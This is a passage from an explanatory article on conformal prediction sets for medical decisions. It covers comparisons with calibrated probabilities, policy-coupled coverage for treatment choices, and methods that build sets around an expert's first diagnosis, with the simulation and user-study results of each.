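Many decisions, though, don't require full calibration. A doctor deciding whether to treat for melanoma needs only its probability, which the clinic can check as a two-label problem. Small errors in that probability, p, also do limited harm. The expected costs of treating and waiting differ by |1 − 21p|, so if the estimate of p is off by at most one percentage point, following it raises the expected cost by at most 0.21 per patient. A clinic with a few possible actions and known costs should therefore first try to calibrate the probabilities that affect those actions. This is harder when hundreds of diagnoses call for different treatments.

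### Comparisons with calibrated probabilities

Kiyani and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with chest X-rays. The patients were healthy or had COVID-19, pneumonia or lung opacity, and the possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. One approach calibrated the model's probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility. The other used the worst-case rule with prediction sets built from the utilities.

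The probability rule had the highest average utility, as the theory predicts. But it chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 2%, the set-based method reduced this to less than 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

These errors reflect the assumed utilities as much as the probabilities. If a patient either has COVID-19 or is healthy, the utility table makes doing nothing the best choice on average until the chance of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A hospital that finds this unacceptable has given untreated COVID-19 too small a penalty.

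Wang and Dobriban repeated the comparison after making most costs for patients with a disease ten times higher. The same calculation then gives a cut-off of about 6%. The method of Kiyani and colleagues did much worse at larger values of α because it ignored the higher costs of labels outside the set. The method with the extra term for those labels had nearly the same average cost as the probability rule and almost eliminated the worst errors. Sets can therefore come close to probabilities on average cost, but did not beat them even in a test designed to show the new method's benefits.

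No doctors took part in these simulations, and the computer followed each rule exactly. There seems to be no published trial that gives people either prediction sets or calibrated probabilities and scores their decisions by cost. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it displayed softmax scores (the network's rescaled outputs) rather than calibrated probabilities, and it scored only labelling. Such a trial could also include a group that sees prediction sets with a calibrated probability beside each label.

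### When the action changes the outcome

Whether a patient recovers depends on the treatment, unlike the diagnosis, which treatment does not change. A model that predicts recovery therefore needs a separate prediction for each treatment, but the clinic sees only the outcome of the treatment it chooses. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, July 2026) extends the theory to such decisions.

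One method builds a set of possible outcomes for each action. A doctor using it finds the worst outcome in each set and chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. For example, if the set for surgery is "recovers" and the set for a cream is "recovers, relapses", the doctor chooses surgery, as long as a recovery after surgery is better than a relapse after the cream.

Even if each treatment's sets have 90% coverage, the chosen treatment's set can be wrong for more than 10% of patients. Suppose the set for surgery is wrongly optimistic for 10% of patients, and the set for the cream is wrongly optimistic for a different 10%. The rule tends to pick whichever treatment looks better, so it could choose surgery for the first group and the cream for the second. The chosen treatment's set would then be wrong for 20% of patients.

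Zheng and Jin instead require the set for the chosen action to contain the resulting outcome with probability at least 1 − α, a requirement they call policy-coupled coverage. They prove that the worst-case rule is then the best rule for someone who wants a high-probability guarantee and knows only the sets. As in the simpler setting, acting on well-designed sets does as well by this standard as choosing actions directly from the true probabilities.

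The method first uses one part of the data to learn a rule for choosing actions, then fixes that rule. It calibrates the sets on other past cases in which the patient received the action the rule would choose. Some patients were less likely than others to receive that action, so the method weights each case by 1 divided by the patient's probability of receiving it. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of surgery and received it gets a weight of 4.

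These probabilities are known in a randomized trial but must be estimated from ordinary medical records. If doctors gave surgery to sicker patients for reasons missing from the records, the weights would not correct for this, and the coverage guarantee could fail. The method also cannot evaluate a treatment that similar patients never received.

The researchers tested the method on a randomized marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom received an email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the shop's website. The assumed utility of emailing a customer was 0.90 if they visited and 0.10 if they did not. The assumed utility of not emailing was 0.25 if they visited and 0.40 if they did not.

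Across values of α from 2% to 20%, the new method kept coverage close to the target and gave higher average utility certificates than the method of Kiyani and colleagues, which ignored the effect of the email. At low α, it produced fewer sets containing both outcomes for customers it did not email. At higher α, it found more customers worth emailing. The reported gain is in guaranteed utility, not the average utility achieved, and the experiment did not include a rule that maximised expected utility from calibrated probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence for modelling the effect of each action, but it does not show whether a clinic should choose treatments with sets or with probabilities.

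## Building the set around the expert's first answer

A dermatologist who has felt a lesion may suspect a basal cell carcinoma that hardly shows in the photograph. In the methods described so far, the model builds the set alone, so this suspicion can affect the decision only afterward. A designer can instead have the expert name one or more diagnoses first and the system then remove labels from that proposal or add to it.

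### Why ask the expert first?

The expert's first answer adds information that only the expert has, and it records their opinion before any advice can influence it. A clinic can then count how often a correct first answer became a wrong final one, instead of estimating this harm from assumptions about how people choose.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that independent judgments are valuable. It uses 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. In the usual design, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the paper's alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has seen no AI advice settles any disagreement. This raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points on average, but needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the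 dataset. The researchers calculated the alternative's accuracy by recombining recorded answers, without running the procedure live.

Their results also show a weakness of asking the expert first. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, the person switched only 34% of the time. The independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of these disagreements. Adding the right diagnosis to a set may therefore do little to help an expert who has already settled on another one.

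### Keeping right answers and recovering missed ones

In October 2025, Noorani and colleagues proposed a conformal method for this order of work. The expert proposes a set H, and the system turns it into a final set C. The designer chooses two numbers, ε and δ, and the system must meet two requirements:

- When H contains the true label, C omits it with probability at most ε.
- When H omits the true label, C contains it with probability at least 1 − δ.

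The researchers call a failure of the first requirement counterfactual harm, and they call the second requirement complementarity. Counterfactual harm concerns the set, unlike the harm measured for strict use, which concerns the expert's final answer. The researchers look for the way to meet both requirements with the smallest sets on average.

Overall coverage follows from the two rates and the expert's performance. If ε is 5%, δ is 30%, and a dermatologist's proposals contain the right diagnosis for 84% of lesions, then coverage is at least 0.84 × 95% + 0.16 × 70% = 91%.

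Noorani and colleagues prove that the best set applies one probability cut-off to the labels the expert named and another to the rest. Including a label adds 1 to the set's length and brings a benefit proportional to the label's probability, p. If λ is the value of coverage relative to length, a label is worth including when λ × p is at least 1, so the cut-off for p is 1/λ. The two requirements generally need different values of λ, and therefore different cut-offs.

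### Two thresholds for three lesions

Suppose the clinic has records of 238 lesions with confirmed diagnoses and the proposals its dermatologists made before seeing any advice. It computes the plain score, 1 minus the model's probability, for each true diagnosis. It then splits the scores into two groups:

1. In 199 cases, the proposal contained the true diagnosis. For ε = 5%, the threshold is the 190th-smallest of these scores, since 200 × 0.95 = 190. Say it is 0.95.
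2. In the other 39 cases, the proposal missed the true diagnosis. For δ = 30%, the threshold is the 28th-smallest of these scores, since 40 × 0.70 = 28. Say it is 0.75.

The set then keeps a diagnosis that the dermatologist named if its probability is at least 0.05, and adds one they didn't name if its probability is at least 0.25. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary conformal sets from earlier.

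| Lesion | Dermatologist names | Final set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Melanoma | Mole | Mole |
| B | Basal cell carcinoma | Mole, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma | Mole, melanoma |
| C | Melanoma, dermatofibroma | Mole, melanoma, dermatofibroma | Mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis, basal cell carcinoma |

For lesion B, the final set keeps a carcinoma that the ordinary set leaves out. For lesion C, the proposal shortens the set. For lesion A, the system removes melanoma, the only diagnosis the dermatologist named, because the model gives it a probability of 0.04. The harm limit, like ordinary coverage, includes no special protection for melanomas, but a clinic could forbid the system to remove a melanoma that a doctor has named. That rule would only add labels, so both guarantees would still hold.

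The theorem assumes that the probabilities are exact and that the expert's proposal depends only on the information they are based on. Under those conditions the proposal could not shorten the sets, because a single cut-off on exact probabilities already gives the shortest sets for a given overall coverage, as Ha's 1997 result implies. The proposal is useful because real models' probabilities are inaccurate, or because the expert has information the model lacks. The guarantees hold in both cases, but the two-threshold sets may no longer be the shortest possible.

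### Calibrating once or after every case

For fixed thresholds, applying the usual rank argument within each group guarantees both rates. If no scores tie, coverage exceeds its target by less than 1/200 when the proposal contains the true diagnosis and by less than 1/40 when it doesn't.

The group of missed diagnoses is likely to be small, especially with good experts. If a dermatologist is wrong in one case out of ten, a clinic that records 1,000 proposals has only 100 cases for setting the recovery threshold. For a 70% target, the recovery rate would then vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

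The recorded proposals also have to resemble future ones. Thresholds based on specialists' proposals may not suit trainees, who miss different diagnoses. Experts may also change how they make proposals once they know the system, a change Noorani and colleagues call "Human-to-AI Adaptation". For example, a dermatologist who learns that the system removes unlikely diagnoses might start naming more of them.

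An online version handles such changes much as the method of Gibbs and Candès does, but it keeps two thresholds and adjusts one of them after each confirmed diagnosis. If the expert had named the true label, the threshold for named labels goes up by η × (1 − ε) when the set left that label out and down by η × ε when the set included it, where η is the step size. If the expert had not named the true label, the threshold for unnamed labels moves in the same way, with δ in place of ε.

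The guarantee again holds only over time, and it can be loose. With η = 0.05 and ε = 5%, after 1,000 cases in which the expert was right, the harm rate is guaranteed only to be within about 2 points of its target. If the expert was wrong in another 200 cases, the recovery rate is guaranteed only to be within about 10 points of 70%. A larger η tightens these limits but makes set lengths fluctuate more.

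### Shorter sets in simulations

Noorani and colleagues tested fixed thresholds on noisy photographs in 16 categories and on synthetic patient records. They matched the coverage of the model's own conformal sets to that of the combined sets, though imperfectly for GPT-4o. Each cell in this table gives coverage and average set length.

| Cases and model | Labels the "expert" names | Proposal | Combined set | Model alone |
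|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, heavy noise | 1 | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Photographs, heavy noise | 2 | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Photographs, lighter noise | 1 | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Photographs, lighter noise | 2 | 96%, 2.00 | 98%, 1.77 | 98%, 2.10 |
| Patient records, GPT-4o | 1 | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Patient records, GPT-4o | 2 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
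| Patient records, GPT-5 | 1 | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| Patient records, GPT-5 | 2 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The combined sets were shorter than the model's own in every row, by at least 1.8 labels with GPT-4o but by at most 0.3 with the stronger GPT-5. The gain may be even smaller with the models of late 2026. Under lighter noise, the model's own sets averaged 2.27 labels in one row and 2.10 in the next, even though coverage was slightly higher in the second, so chance differences between data splits probably account for part of the gain.

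These proposals were stand-ins for an individual expert's answer. For the photographs, the researchers pooled many people's answers and used the most common ones. Under heavy noise, the most common answer was right 72% of the time, compared with about 60% for individuals. For the patient records, a rule-based diagnostic program supplied the proposals. In a third test, on predicting crime rates, the researchers simulated the expert's guess by adding random noise to the true rate.

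The researchers also tested the online version while conditions changed. In one run the proposals grew from two labels to three, and in another the patients became steadily older. The online thresholds kept both error rates near their targets, while the error rates drifted away under fixed thresholds. These tests measured the coverage and length of the sets, and nobody used a set to make a decision.

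### Several rounds of exchange

A doctor might want to question the system's set, add a detail and see a new set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, a February 2026 paper by the same four researchers, extends the method to such conversations. In each round, the person gives a set and a message, and the AI replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop, and the system learns the true label afterwards.

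With several rounds, it is no longer obvious what it means for the expert to have had the right answer. A dermatologist might name melanoma in the first round and drop it in the second. The user therefore specifies a rule for when the system must protect a label, for instance:

- The person named it in the current round.
- The person named it in each of the last two rounds.
- The person named it at least once.

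Another rule specifies when the system must supply a label, such as when the person's last set omits it. Any round could be the last, so the system applies this rule in every round as if it were the last.

A case counts as a harm error if, in any round, the AI's set omits the true label when the protection rule applies to that label. Recovery errors are counted the same way. The system keeps its thresholds fixed during a case and adjusts them afterwards. It cannot calibrate them once on old conversations, because each set it shows can change what the person proposes next. After T cases, the share with each type of error is at most its target plus (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the added term is about 2 percentage points.

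These shares are calculated over all cases, whereas the single-round method measures harm only among cases where the expert had the correct answer, and recovery only among cases where the expert missed it. If a dermatologist's last set misses the correct diagnosis in 20% of cases, a system with a 20% target for recovery errors could meet that target without supplying any missing diagnoses. A clinic should therefore set this target well below the rate at which its doctors miss the correct diagnosis.

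### Tests with simulated doctors and real people

The researchers first simulated the conversations with two language models. GPT-4o-mini played a physician who knew the patient's age, sex and first symptoms, while DeepSeek-Chat had other clinical evidence. The simulated physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the harm target was looser, and recovered more missed diagnoses when the recovery target was stricter. However, the researchers instructed it not to "stubbornly repeat" its previous answer and told it that the AI's suggestions were informed by evidence it couldn't see, so it was probably easier to sway than a real physician.

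They then recruited 50 people online to count shapes in cluttered images, for a total of 1,000 trials. Participants saw an image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. A Gemini model analyzed a degraded copy of the image, and the system showed a set based on its output. Participants looked again for half a second and revised their range, then saw an updated set and gave a final range. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of the system:

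| Version | Target for harm errors | Target for recovery errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Participants abandoned right answers more often with version B than with version A, and recovered missed answers more often with version A than with version C. Both targets therefore affected people's final answers in the expected direction, although each version had only about 17 participants.

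Results varied widely with the system's performance on each trial. With version A, people who started with the right count in their range dropped it 5.1% of the time when the system made no harm error and 35.3% of the time when it did. With version B, people who started without the right count added it in 35.8% of trials when the system supplied it and 6.4% when it didn't. These comparisons are not randomized, and the images on which the system failed may also have been harder for people.

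### Did final decisions improve?

The shape-counting study had no group that worked without the AI, so it cannot show whether people did better with the system than they would have alone. In a hypothetical example, a dermatologist names the right diagnosis for 840 of 1,000 lesions, and the system meets the single-round targets of ε = 5% and δ = 30%. The system would keep the right diagnosis for 798 of the 840 and drop it for 42. At the study's rates above, the dermatologist would abandon about 41 of the 798 right answers and 15 of the 42. The system would supply the right diagnosis for 112 of the 160 lesions the dermatologist missed, and the dermatologist would recover about 43 of the 160. The system would therefore do slightly more harm than good, with about 56 right answers lost and 43 gained. Some of the abandoned answers may have come from looking at the image a second time, but measuring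 how many would require a group that got the second look without the AI.

Other kinds of advice have improved clinicians' final answers after they committed to a first one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported on 70 clinicians who diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4, which gave written analysis and criticism rather than conformal sets. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, not significantly different from 82%. The AI alone scored 87%.

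The trial also suggests that a model that can read the expert's proposal may repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first and 3% of the time otherwise, even though the AI had been instructed to ignore the clinician's answers. A model that repeats the expert's answers is less able to supply what the expert missed. The single-round method can avoid this by computing the model's probabilities without the proposal, but in a conversation the model reads everything the expert writes.

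### The cost of committing first

The evidence is mixed on whether answering before the AI takes experts longer. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who hadn't always followed the instructions, the difference was statistically significant, at 723 seconds versus 631. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found no increase in time among 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs. Those who had to answer first rarely revised their findings, and they agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

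Both studies used difficult cases, but a clinic also sees many easy ones. In the earlier invented workload, 700 of 1,000 lesions had single-label sets that took five seconds each to confirm. If proposing a diagnosis first added ten seconds to each of these, the dermatologist would spend almost two more hours on lesions where the proposal would seldom change the set. The clinic could ask for proposals only when the model's ordinary set has several labels, provided it fixes this rule beforehand and calibrates the two thresholds on cases selected in the same way. The dermatologist would then know from the request that the model was unsure.
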